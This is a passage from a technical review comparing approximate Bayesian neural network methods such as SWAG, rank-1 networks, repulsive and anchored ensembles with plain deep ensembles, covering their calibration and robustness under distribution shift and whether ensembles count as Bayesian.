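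The last two premises are in some tension. The explanation of why ensembles win requires predictions to vary little within a mode, but filling in the modes is worthwhile only if those predictions vary enough to matter. Both can be true if the variation is small but not negligible, and Wilson and Izmailov do expect a larger gain from a new mode than from more samples in an old one. The argument therefore predicts only a modest advantage over a plain ensemble, which could disappear if the Gaussians fit their modes poorly.

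### How SWAG fills in a mode

Maddox and colleagues give the following procedure for SWAG:

1. Start from a trained network and run stochastic gradient descent at a high constant learning rate. Record the weights at regular intervals, for example after each epoch (one pass over the training data). This gives $T$ settings $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$.
2. Take their mean, $\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}=\frac1T\sum_i\theta_i$. The mean is a usable network in its own right, and stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is the name for stopping here.
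3. Compute how much each weight varied on its own, as the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean: $\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}=\mathrm{diag}\big(\overline{\theta^2}-\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}^2\big)$.
4. For each of the last $K$ recorded settings, subtract the running mean at that time. Put the $K$ differences side by side as the columns of a matrix $\hat D$. The low-rank covariance is $\Sigma_{\mathrm{low}}=\frac{1}{K-1}\hat D\hat D^{\top}$.
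5. Combine the two parts into one Gaussian, $\mathcal N\big(\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}},\tfrac12(\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}+\Sigma_{\mathrm{low}})\big)$. The factor of one half is there because both parts already contain the variance of each weight.
6. Draw new networks from the Gaussian and average their predictions. If the network uses batch normalisation, recompute its statistics for every draw.

A draw requires only random numbers and the stored columns:

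$$\tilde\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2$$

Here $z_1$ contains one standard Gaussian number for each weight, and $z_2$ contains only $K$ numbers. The $z_1$ term perturbs each weight independently, as a mean-field Gaussian would. The $z_2$ term shifts all the weights together along directions they moved in during training, so SWAG can represent correlations between weights without storing a full covariance matrix.

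SWAG is motivated by a theory that treats the path of gradient descent as a sample from the posterior. Maddox and colleagues found that the theory's assumptions fail for deep networks. But along the directions covered by the training path, a few dozen out of millions, the posterior looked approximately Gaussian around the solution. SWAG's Gaussian also fitted its shape well, which supports the method in those directions.

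MultiSWAG repeats the procedure from $M$ random starts and mixes the resulting Gaussians with equal weight:

$$q(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal N\big(\theta_{\mathrm{SWA}}^{(m)},\Sigma^{(m)}\big)$$

Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian, so ten training runs gave 200 networks to average. They also tested MultiSWA, which averages only the networks at the $M$ centres and needs the same computation at prediction time as an ensemble of $M$ networks. Like an ensemble, MultiSWA has one point per mode, but that point is the average of the visited weights instead of the weights where ordinary training stopped. Any further gain from MultiSWAG must come from the spread around that point.

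### MultiSWAG on corrupted images

Wilson and Izmailov followed the CIFAR-10-C design of Ovadia and colleagues. They left out frost, which they had trouble generating, and included Gaussian blur. For each corruption they varied the number of independent training runs and measured the log-likelihood.

With only a few runs, MultiSWAG and MultiSWA both beat the deep ensemble under Gaussian blur of every strength. Under mild blur, MultiSWAG's advantage was mainly limited to small ensembles, but under strong blur it stayed well ahead even with many runs. Other corruptions showed similar trends. With ten runs for every method, MultiSWAG had the best log-likelihood and MultiSWA also beat the ensemble, with larger differences at higher strengths. MultiSWAG was also the best calibrated under strong corruption. Wilson and Izmailov present these results as curves and box plots, so there are no exact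 margins to compare with other studies.

The experiment held training time equal, but MultiSWAG averaged 20 times as many networks per prediction as the ensemble. The extra networks can't be the whole explanation, because MultiSWA beat the ensemble without them. MultiSWA uses a single point in each mode, so some of the improvement over the ensemble came from better-placed points rather than averaging within modes. The best evidence for averaging within modes is MultiSWAG's lead over MultiSWA under strong corruption.

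Wilson and Izmailov also report an experiment without distribution shift on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. When they shuffled 20% of the training labels, the error of single networks first rose and then fell as the networks got wider. SWAG reduced this effect and MultiSWAG removed it. But they didn't include a plain ensemble, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using several modes and how much from averaging over weights around each mode.

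### Rank-1 networks

Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, report numbers that allow a more exact comparison with ensembles. Lakshminarayanan is an author of this paper too. Their method treats only a small part of the network as uncertain. Each layer has an ordinary weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, which training fits as a point estimate. Two vectors, $r$ with $m$ entries and $s$ with $d$ entries, rescale it:

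$$W'_{ij}=W_{ij}\,r_i\,s_j$$

Variational inference fits a distribution to $r$ and $s$ alone. For a layer with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, this reduces the number of uncertain quantities from a million to two thousand, which makes it practical to fit several distributions at once. The main experiments used a mixture of four components, each with its own $r$ and $s$ and all sharing $W$. Dusenberry and colleagues compared a training objective that scores the components' averaged prediction with one that scores each component separately and averages the scores. The second objective, which corresponds to how deep ensembles train, worked better on test data.

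The table gives averages over all the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Log loss and calibration error are better when lower.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C log loss | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C calibration error | CIFAR-100-C log loss | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.05 | 76.1% | 0.153 | 2.70 | 51.3% | 0.239 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 1.46 | 71.3% | 0.181 | 3.48 | 48.0% | 0.299 |
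| BatchEnsemble | 1.02 | 77.5% | 0.129 | 2.49 | 54.1% | 0.191 |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 0.84 | 76.7% | 0.080 | 2.24 | 53.8% | 0.117 |
| Rank-1, Cauchy | 0.74 | 80.5% | 0.090 | 2.04 | 57.8% | 0.142 |
| Deep ensemble of narrower networks, equal total size | 0.84 | 77.2% | 0.089 | 2.19 | 53.7% | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble of full-size networks | 0.81 | 77.9% | 0.087 | 2.27 | 54.1% | 0.138 |

The Cauchy version, named after a distribution with much heavier tails than a Gaussian, beat both ensembles on accuracy and log loss with a quarter as many weights as the full-size ensemble. It was slightly worse calibrated than either ensemble, and each prediction took 16 forward passes, compared with four for the Gaussian version, because it drew four samples from each component. The margins were small on corrupted ImageNet photographs. The Gaussian version had a log loss of 2.95 and 42.9% accuracy, against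 2.98 and 42.1% for an ensemble with more than five times as many weights. The ensemble was again slightly better calibrated.

Ensembles had lower log loss than rank-1 networks on the ordinary test images of all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the full-size ensemble scored 0.114 and the best rank-1 network 0.120. The ensemble also had the lowest log loss when predicting patient deaths from hospital records, at 0.206 against 0.209, in a test without shift.

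A rank-1 network with four components is a kind of ensemble, and its performance depends on having several components. Dusenberry and colleagues tried mixtures of one, two, four, eight and 16 components on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, and results improved up to eight. They suspect the decline at 16 came from a memory limit that forced them to use fewer distinct images in each training step. Full mean-field variational inference, with one mode and uncertainty in every weight, did worse than the single network despite an extensive search for good settings.

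BatchEnsemble is almost the same method without the spread, since it has several pairs of $r$ and $s$ but only a single point for each. On CIFAR-10-C, adding the spread cut the log loss from 1.02 to 0.84 with Gaussians and to 0.74 with Cauchy distributions. This is good evidence that adding spread around each mode can help under shift. The benefit may not carry over to deep ensembles, though. BatchEnsemble's members share nearly all their weights and can end up close together, so the spread may supply variety that separate training runs already provide.

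### Samplers and a variational optimiser

*Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) aims to reach several modes in a single training run. Its method resembles SGLD, except that the step size repeatedly jumps to a high value and then shrinks. The large steps at the start of a cycle move the weights out of the current mode, and the small, noisy steps at the end collect samples around the weights' new location. Together, the samples work much like an ensemble, although there is no guarantee that each cycle ends in a new mode.

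Dusenberry and colleagues cite the sampler's ImageNet result as 77.1% accuracy and a log loss of 0.888 from nine samples. Their own Gaussian rank-1 network reached 77.3% and 0.886, and their deep ensemble reached 77.5% and 0.877. These figures are all for ordinary test photographs. Dusenberry and colleagues predicted that rank-1 networks might do better than the sampler on calibration or shifted data, but did not test this.

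Variational inference has also improved since its failures in the 2019 benchmark. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, present IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), an optimiser that fits a Gaussian over the network's weights during ordinary training. At each step it samples weights from the current Gaussian and uses the gradient at that sample to update the mean and an estimate of the loss's curvature along each weight. Weights with higher curvature get a smaller variance. Shen and colleagues report that IVON matches or beats Adam when training large networks from scratch, including GPT-2, with better predictive uncertainty and nearly the same amount of computation. IVON is a single-mode method, so these results don't depend on an ensemble.

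IVON had mixed results when Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues tested it independently on four datasets in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025). On CIFAR-10, a small network had a better log-likelihood when trained with IVON than with ordinary training (−0.179 against −0.222), but a larger network did slightly worse (−0.225 against −0.215). IVON did much worse on film-review sentences and never reached a meaningful solution on a task about molecules, though Jordahn and colleagues think more tuning would probably have helped. Well-tuned ensembles of IVON networks detected foreign inputs better than plain ensembles did.

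*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) combines separate training runs with sampling to address the slowness of samplers, even on small networks. The method trains several networks in the usual way, starts a sampler from each solution and averages over all the samples, so it is itself an ensemble. The sampler moves the weights at constant speed, with the gradient and some random noise changing the direction, and it omits the accept-or-reject step of HMC. Sommer and colleagues emphasise efficiency and predictable compute requirements, neither of which is a result about shifted data.

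A successor, *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), adapts the sampler to use gradients from small batches so it can handle larger problems. It describes ensembles of this type as state of the art for uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks. That supports using several starting points, but it doesn't establish that sampling around each one beats a plain ensemble under distribution shift.

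### A direct test of filling in the modes

Many of these comparisons change several things at once. A rank-1 network differs from a deep ensemble in its training objective, its number of weights and its treatment of each mode. Jordahn and colleagues isolated the effect of how each mode is treated by comparing the same trained networks with and without a distribution around their weights.

They trained every network 30 times from different random starts. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, judging the sentiment of film-review sentences, and predicting an energy of small molecules. Around each of the 30 solutions they then fitted three approximations:

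- SWAG;
- a last-layer Laplace approximation;
- the same Laplace approximation refined by a normalising flow, a learned transformation that can bend a Gaussian into a better-fitting shape.

Finally, they assembled ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members, with 30 random combinations at each size. They averaged 200 samples for every Bayesian prediction. They also tested ensembles of SWA solutions, also called MultiSWA.

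These are the log-likelihoods and calibration errors on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images:

| Members | Plain log-likelihood | MultiSWA log-likelihood | MultiSWAG log-likelihood | Laplace log-likelihood | Plain calibration error | MultiSWAG calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.022 | −1.002 | −0.960 | −0.997 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
| 2 | −0.885 | −0.876 | −0.863 | −0.884 | 0.019 | 0.037 |
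| 5 | −0.799 | −0.796 | −0.802 | −0.813 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| 10 | −0.770 | −0.768 | −0.782 | −0.792 | 0.044 | 0.073 |
| 20 | −0.755 | −0.754 | −0.772 | −0.779 | 0.049 | 0.079 |

SWAG's Gaussian clearly improved a single network. The advantage had disappeared by five members, and the plain ensemble was ahead at ten and 20. On CIFAR-10, with the smaller of two networks, the plain ensemble overtook MultiSWAG between five and ten members, and at 20 it scored −0.139 to MultiSWAG's −0.143. The differences between large ensembles are small, but the plain ensemble was ahead on most tasks. The main exception was the molecular data, where some Bayesian ensembles kept a slight lead. Ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout also stayed ahead on the molecular data and the film reviews, which Jordahn and colleagues attribute to better regularisation (protection against overfitting during training) rather than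 to averaging within modes.

A shortage of samples does not explain the Bayesian ensembles' poor performance, because performance had levelled off by 200 samples. Equal weighting of the members does not explain it either, because the best weights, when fitted to the data, were almost exactly equal.

In the most informative check, Jordahn and colleagues shrank the distributions by multiplying each covariance by a factor between 1 and 0.001. At the lower end, MultiSWAG became MultiSWA and the Laplace ensemble became a plain one. In nearly every case on the two CIFAR datasets, a narrower distribution gave a better log-likelihood than the original. For MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10, some intermediate widths beat both the full distribution and the plain ensemble, especially with five or ten members. Some spread can therefore help, but the usual fitting method gives too much for an ensemble.

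The calibration errors suggest why. Each Gaussian was tuned to make one network predict well on its own, which mostly means correcting its overconfidence. Averaging several networks lowers confidence again, so a group of well-calibrated members can become underconfident. Jordahn and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation and suggest tuning the members together. They also mention poor priors and crude approximations, which assume a Gaussian shape or treat only the last layer as uncertain. The Gaussian assumption doesn't explain the CIFAR-100 result very well, because the normalising flow allows a more flexible shape, yet with 20 members it scored −0.805, worse than the plain Laplace approximation.

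All these explanations assume that averaging over the true posterior would give good predictions if it were feasible. An experiment with HMC gives reason to doubt this under distribution shift.

Bayesian ensembles kept their advantage in detecting foreign inputs. Jordahn and colleagues measured how well each method separated familiar inputs from foreign ones, such as financial news for a network trained on film reviews. With few members, Bayesian ensembles did this better than deep ensembles and also predicted better on familiar inputs. With 10 or 20 members, they still had the higher AUROC, by a very small margin, but their predictions on familiar inputs were worse than those of deep ensembles. The best approximation for detecting foreign inputs varied with the dataset and the network. On the molecules, MultiSWA did better than MultiSWAG, so even there the improvement did not come from the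 spread.

They advise practitioners to use a plain ensemble if there is enough memory for many members, and to consider a last-layer Laplace approximation if there isn't. Memory use alone makes MultiSWAG hard to justify, because with the 100 stored directions they used for most networks, each member takes up roughly as much space as 100 ordinary networks.

None of this contradicts Wilson and Izmailov's CIFAR-10-C results, because Jordahn and colleagues did not test on corrupted images. MultiSWAG may still be better than a large plain ensemble when the images are badly degraded, and Sørensen and colleagues also found that multi-mode methods did better on their sleep recordings. The newer results do cast doubt on the premise that a distribution around each solution improves an ensemble of any size. On in-distribution data, the approximations now in use help small ensembles and usually make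 large ones slightly worse. The evidence for covering several modes is stronger, since every method in the CIFAR-100 table gained log-likelihood each time the ensemble grew, although both calibration errors rose from two members onwards.

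## Whether a deep ensemble is itself Bayesian

The evidence for covering several modes supports Bayesian methods only if a deep ensemble is one of them. In the 2019 benchmark, deep ensembles mostly outperformed several single-mode Bayesian approximations. This result favours a multi-mode approximation over single-mode ones if a deep ensemble is a rough Bayesian model average, and a non-Bayesian method over Bayesian averaging if it isn't.

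Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, for a theoretical reason as well as a practical one. Bayesian model averaging assumes that one candidate model is true, and it spreads probability over several only because the data have not yet identified it. They call this soft model selection. An ensemble gives all its members equal weight however much data there is, so it combines models instead of selecting one. They expected combining to work better when no candidate is true, as is normal with neural networks. They also warned that even exact Bayesian averaging need not be robust under shift.

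Wilson and Izmailov interpret a deep ensemble as a coarse Bayesian model average. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) reconstruct their reasoning in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*: with the usual priors, most of the posterior's mass should lie near the weights that fit the training data best. Training finds such weights, so each member can stand in for a sample from the posterior.

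### Point masses and the posterior

A deep ensemble with trained weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ corresponds to this distribution over weights:

$$q_{\mathrm{ens}}(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta_{\theta_m}(\theta)$$

Each $\delta_{\theta_m}$ is a point mass, which puts all its probability on one exact setting. Averaging predictions over $q_{\mathrm{ens}}$ gives the ensemble's prediction exactly.

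The equal weights are not a fault in themselves. Samples from HMC count equally too, but HMC draws more of them from regions with more posterior mass. Ensemble members reach their modes differently, as Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove for an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps. Let $Q_0$ be the distribution of the random starting weights, and let $A_i$ be the set of starting points from which training ends at the minimum $\hat\theta_i$. After long training, each member follows the distribution

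$$q_\infty=\sum_i Q_0(A_i)\,\delta_{\hat\theta_i}$$

The posterior mass around a minimum does not appear in this formula. If 70% of random starts lead to a mode that holds 20% of the posterior mass, about 70% of the members end up there. The proof assumes countably many separate minima, whereas real networks usually have continuous families of them. Wild and colleagues argue that the dependence on the starting distribution remains in that case.

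A point mass also has no width, which matters in high dimensions because the peak of a distribution may not be a typical sample. For a Gaussian over a million independent weights, nearly all the mass lies about a thousand standard deviations from the centre. MultiSWAG is one attempt to add this width.

Adding members improves the estimate of $q_\infty$ but does not bring the ensemble closer to the posterior. For this reason, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025), a study of El Niño prediction, describes ensembles as a discrete approximation of a Bayesian model average but not Bayesian in the classical sense.

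### A force between members

D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train the members together and make them push each other apart. Their argument treats the members as a cloud of particles with density $\rho$ and asks how each particle should move to reduce the KL divergence from $\rho$ to the posterior as fast as possible. The answer comes from the theory of Wasserstein gradient flows, which extends steepest descent from points to whole distributions:

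$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\nabla\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D)-\nabla\log\rho(\theta)$$

The first term is ordinary training, which pulls every member towards a peak. The second pushes members away from places where the cloud is dense. The two cancel everywhere only when $\rho$ has the same shape as the posterior. A plain ensemble has only the first term, so its members converge to the peaks.

Nobody knows $\rho$ from a handful of members, so D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate it with a kernel $k$, a function that is large when two members are close and small when they are far apart:

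$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\epsilon\left(\nabla\log p(\theta_i\mid\mathcal D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{\theta_i}k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}\right)$$

This estimate becomes exact as the number of members goes to infinity, and the ensemble converges to the posterior only in that limit. The title's claim therefore applies to an infinite ensemble, and the theory gives no bound on the error with five or ten members.

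Two members can also be far apart in weight space yet predict identically, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore tried a second version, which repels members in function space. It compares their outputs on a batch of training inputs and converts the repulsion between outputs into a change of weights. On a toy regression problem, this version's uncertainty was close to HMC's in the gap between two clusters of data, where weight-space repulsion and the plain ensemble were both overconfident.

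The results on images were mixed. The table gives the range over three ways of estimating the force. The AUROC measures how well entropy detects foreign inputs, which were handwritten digits for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and house numbers for CIFAR-10.

| Data | Ensemble | Accuracy | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | plain | 91.1% | 0.129 | 0.958 |
| FashionMNIST | repulsion in weight space | 91.2–91.3% | 0.128–0.130 | 0.960–0.968 |
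| FashionMNIST | repulsion in function space | 91.2–91.3% | 0.124–0.125 | 0.969–0.971 |
| CIFAR-10 | plain | 85.6% | 0.277 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 | repulsion in weight space | 85.6–85.9% | 0.275–0.276 | 0.832–0.838 |
| CIFAR-10 | repulsion in function space | 84.8–84.9% | 0.282–0.288 | 0.791–0.795 |

Function-space repulsion, the version that looked most like HMC on the toy problem, was the worst of the three on CIFAR-10. D'Angelo and Fortuin write that all their methods are more accurate than plain ensembles, but their CIFAR-10 results contradict this. Researchers have since applied repulsion to other quantities, such as the members' internal features or the gradients of their outputs with respect to the input, according to *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024).

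### Anchors and fixed random functions

Two other corrections leave the members independent. In *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) use anchoring, a randomised-prior technique. They draw a random anchor point from the prior for each member and penalise the member's distance from that point, rather than from zero as in ordinary training. If the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian in the weights, some distribution of anchors reproduces the posterior exactly, but finding it requires a covariance that is unknown for real networks. Drawing anchors from the prior gives the ensemble the right mean but usually too little variance. For a single weight with prior variance 1 and posterior variance 0.25, the anchored ensemble has variance $0.25^2=0.0625$. The variance is correct for weights that the training data do not constrain at all, and these weights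 can strongly affect predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, study infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. The predictions of an ensemble of these networks follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, but this process is not the posterior for any prior. One kernel describes how much the untrained networks vary, and a different one, the neural tangent kernel, describes how training changes them. For a posterior, the two would need to match. The untrained networks vary too little, so He and colleagues add to each member a random function that training cannot alter. Each trained member is then an exact posterior sample in the infinite-width limit. They also prove that, in this limit and with infinitely many members in both ensembles, the corrected ensemble is never more confident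 than the plain one.

### One objective for ensembles and variational inference

Wild and colleagues derive both kinds of method from a single objective, defined over probability distributions $Q$ on the weights:

$$L(Q)=\int\ell(\theta)\,dQ(\theta)+\lambda\,D(Q,P)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, $P$ is a reference distribution such as the prior, $D$ measures the distance between the two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\ell$ is the negative log-likelihood, $P$ is the prior, $D$ is the KL divergence and $\lambda=1$, the minimiser is the Bayesian posterior. On this account, standard variational inference targets the posterior but searches too narrow a family of distributions, such as Gaussians. A plain ensemble can move its members anywhere, but it has $\lambda=0$, which removes the term needed to make the posterior its target.

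Restoring the KL term adds random noise to each member's training, which gives an ensemble of Langevin samplers. Each member then converges to the posterior if it runs long enough. Wild and colleagues also built a version with both noise and repulsion and proved that it converges to the unique minimiser of its objective as the number of members and the training time go to infinity. That minimiser is not the ordinary posterior, because the repulsion comes from an extra term in $D$, so the repulsive ensemble is not strictly Bayesian.

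These guarantees made little practical difference. On eight small regression datasets, without shift, the plain ensemble had the lowest average log loss on three, the noisy ensemble on three and the noisy repulsive ensemble on two. Wild and colleagues explain this with a toy loss that has 2,000 minima and an ensemble of 20 members. From the same starting points, all three methods led the members to the same minima, and 16 of the 20 shared their minimum with no other member. Noise and repulsion moved members around within their minima but almost never out of them. With so many minima, an ensemble this small cannot approach the limit in which the methods differ.

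### Learning the prior from the data

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues reach the opposite verdict, that ensembles are exactly Bayesian, by letting the data choose the prior. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. Variational inference with a learnable prior $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

over both $q$ and $\pi$. If $\pi$ can be any distribution at all, setting it equal to $q$ makes the penalty zero. Only the fit to the data remains, and it is best when $q$ puts all its mass on weights that maximise the likelihood. Every such setting has the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged and the posterior equals it. An ensemble whose members all maximise the likelihood is one of these solutions. The proof assumes that the likelihood has a positive maximum, that the prior is completely unrestricted, and that $q$ is flexible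 enough to match the resulting posterior.

This does not contradict Wild and colleagues, who fix the prior in advance. But the result applies to real ensembles only if the members fit the training data equally well, and even small differences violate that condition. Suppose two members trained on 50,000 images differ in average log-likelihood by 0.0001 per image. The total difference is 5, so with equal prior weights the better member would have $e^5$, or about 148, times the posterior weight of the other, and the posterior would be close to a single network.

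A point mass on one maximum-likelihood network satisfies the same conditions, so by this argument an ordinary single network also performs exact Bayesian averaging. The argument therefore can't explain why five networks do better than one. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that such a prior arguably trivialises Bayesian inference, and that their result doesn't identify which of the many optimal priors gives the best uncertainty estimates. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) makes the weaker claim that ensembles are an approximate Bayesian method under stated assumptions.

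### Corrected ensembles on shifted data

McAfee and Barnes cite work by D'Angelo and Fortuin and by Wild and colleagues when they write that even ensembles with convergence guarantees don't beat plain ones. The cited experiments used ordinary test data and inputs from other datasets, so they show little about performance on labelled data that have shifted.

He and colleagues ran the most relevant test. They trained on the first 700,000 records of a 2008 flight-delay dataset, in date order, and tested on five later blocks of 100,000, the last starting at record five million. Their corrected ensembles had slightly worse log loss than plain ones when there was little or no shift, and better log loss as the shift grew. On all five blocks combined, they also made smaller errors at every level of confidence. One would expect this from their theorem, since extra caution slightly worsens predictions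 on familiar data and helps when plain ensembles are overconfident. The corrected ensembles also had a large advantage when trained on handwritten digits and tested on a mixture of digits and letters, but there was no clear difference for CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

Pearce and colleagues measured how often ensembles of five networks made predictions with at least 90% confidence. The anchored ensemble did so on 25% of distorted FashionMNIST images, against 36% for an ensemble trained without any penalty on the weights. But the anchored ensemble also made fewer such predictions on its training data (63% against 73%) and was less accurate on ordinary test images (88.0% against 89.0%). Without a proper score on the distorted images, we can't tell whether its lower confidence there is an improvement or excessive caution.

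The flight data show that the corrections can help under shift, but there is too little evidence to say that they usually do. The flight result also doesn't prove that the corrections helped by bringing the ensemble closer to a posterior, because any change that made the plain ensemble less confident might have had a similar effect.

### What the label changes

In the strict sense, a Bayesian method starts from a prior fixed in advance and approaches the resulting posterior as computation increases. A plain deep ensemble does not do this. The strict definition is useful because engineers can use it to predict what more computation will achieve. Under this definition, "Bayesian networks lose to ensembles" fairly summarizes many benchmark results, but applies only to the approximations that researchers ran. Mean-field variational inference and dropout can lose badly even if the exact posterior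 would predict well.

Wilson and Izmailov use a looser definition, in which a method is Bayesian to the extent that it averages over different settings of the weights that explain the data. A deep ensemble then qualifies, and its advantage over single-mode methods becomes an advantage of one Bayesian approximation over another. This definition helps readers compare methods by what they average over, but it makes the Bayesian view hard to refute. A defender can credit every success of an ensemble to Bayesian averaging and blame every failure of a variational network on its approximation. But Jensen's inequality guarantees that averaging any set of models, Bayesian or not, improves on the average member.

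## Whether size, cost or recalibration explains the ranking

Deep ensembles may rank well in the benchmarks because of their size, training compute and calibration, whether or not they count as Bayesian. A ten-member ensemble has ten times as many weights as one network and needs ten times as much training. It is also usually less overconfident than a single network that hasn't been recalibrated. On this view, the ranking depends on which of these differences the experimenters controlled for, and an ensemble is no more robust to shift than an equally good single network.

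### Larger single networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles with single networks that do equally well on ordinary test data. They took 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from earlier studies and added ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five training runs of each. Their ensembles for this comparison had four members. The shifted test sets were of three kinds:

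- CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, new photographs that other researchers had collected and labelled by the original procedures;
- CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its photographs from ImageNet;
- the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Earlier work had found that when networks' accuracy on shifted data is plotted against their accuracy on ordinary data, the points lie close to a line, even for very different architectures. A model is "effectively robust" only if it lies above that line, meaning that it does better on shifted data than its accuracy on ordinary data predicts.

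Abe and colleagues fitted one line to single networks and another to ensembles, relating error on ImageNet to error on ImageNetV2. Each line explained over 99% of the variation, and the two nearly coincided. The researchers saw no difference between the groups on log loss or Brier score either. Ensembles that mixed architectures followed the same trend, and so did Monte Carlo dropout, though the study included only five dropout models.

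They conclude that an ensemble predicts better than its members under shift, but only by as much as its better performance on unshifted data implies. For example, an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks had 94.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, while a single network of the same depth and four times the width had 94.28% and 86.26%. The two also had nearly identical Brier scores on both datasets, and largely the same images accounted for their improvement over a single small network.

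The uncertainty estimates gave a similar result. Ensemble members disagree more on shifted images, and people often assume this disagreement can be used to detect the shift. Each member also tends to be less sure of its own prediction on those images. When Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure on average, the members disagreed by almost the same amount on both. In a toy problem, a Gaussian process, which is an exact Bayesian model, did show more variance away from its training data after the same kind of adjustment for average uncertainty. Abe and colleagues therefore advise against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples.

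The evidence is weaker for calibration than for accuracy. On ImageNet, the line explained only about a tenth of the variation in the main calibration measure, so it predicts little. On CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had somewhat lower expected calibration error, the usual measure, than comparable single networks. Under the heaviest corruption, single networks also deviated from the line, but their results still overlapped with those of ensembles.

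Ovadia and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network did not help under medium or strong corruption. But they tested whether widening one network improved it, without matching accuracy or size, whereas Abe and colleagues looked for single networks that already performed as well as an ensemble. Some wide networks can match an ensemble even if widening a particular network achieves little. If every layer of the wide network in the matched pair is four times as wide as in an ensemble member, the network has about 16 times as many weights as that member and about four times as many as the whole ensemble. Abe and colleagues accept that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward, and still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance.

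### Equal numbers of weights

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, mathematically compare a single model with an ensemble that has the same number of weights. They use random-feature regressors, which are simplified neural networks that pass the input through $D$ fixed random functions and train only the weights that combine the results. If $D$ exceeds the number of training examples, infinitely many sets of weights can fit the examples exactly, and training with weights that start at zero finds the solution with the smallest weights.

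Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a finite budget, $M$ models with $D$ features each are, with high probability, close to one model with all the features:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}h_D^{(m)}(x)\;\approx\;h_{MD}(x)$$

Averaging small models that cannot fit the training data acts as regularisation, so the classical arguments for ensembles still hold for them. In the larger models, the variance between members' predictions equals the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model. This variance therefore measures how much a prediction would change if the model were wider, and generally has no Bayesian interpretation.

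The equivalence is exact without a penalty on the weights and approximate when the penalty is small. Dern and colleagues saw a similar but less pronounced pattern in real networks trained on house prices. However, their theory covers regression with fixed features, while image classifiers learn their features during training.

Dusenberry and colleagues found a larger difference at equal size on CIFAR-10-C. Their ensemble of narrower networks had a clearly lower log loss than one full-size network, so size can't explain the whole advantage. The ensemble was much better calibrated but only about one percentage point more accurate. Much of the difference in log loss may therefore come from overconfidence, which recalibration could reduce.

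### Recalibrating before the comparison

Temperature scaling, which the 2019 benchmark included, changes the predicted probabilities as follows:

$$p_c\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{p_c^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The most probable class stays the same, so accuracy does too. (This temperature applies to predictions, unlike the one in tempering, which applies to the posterior.)

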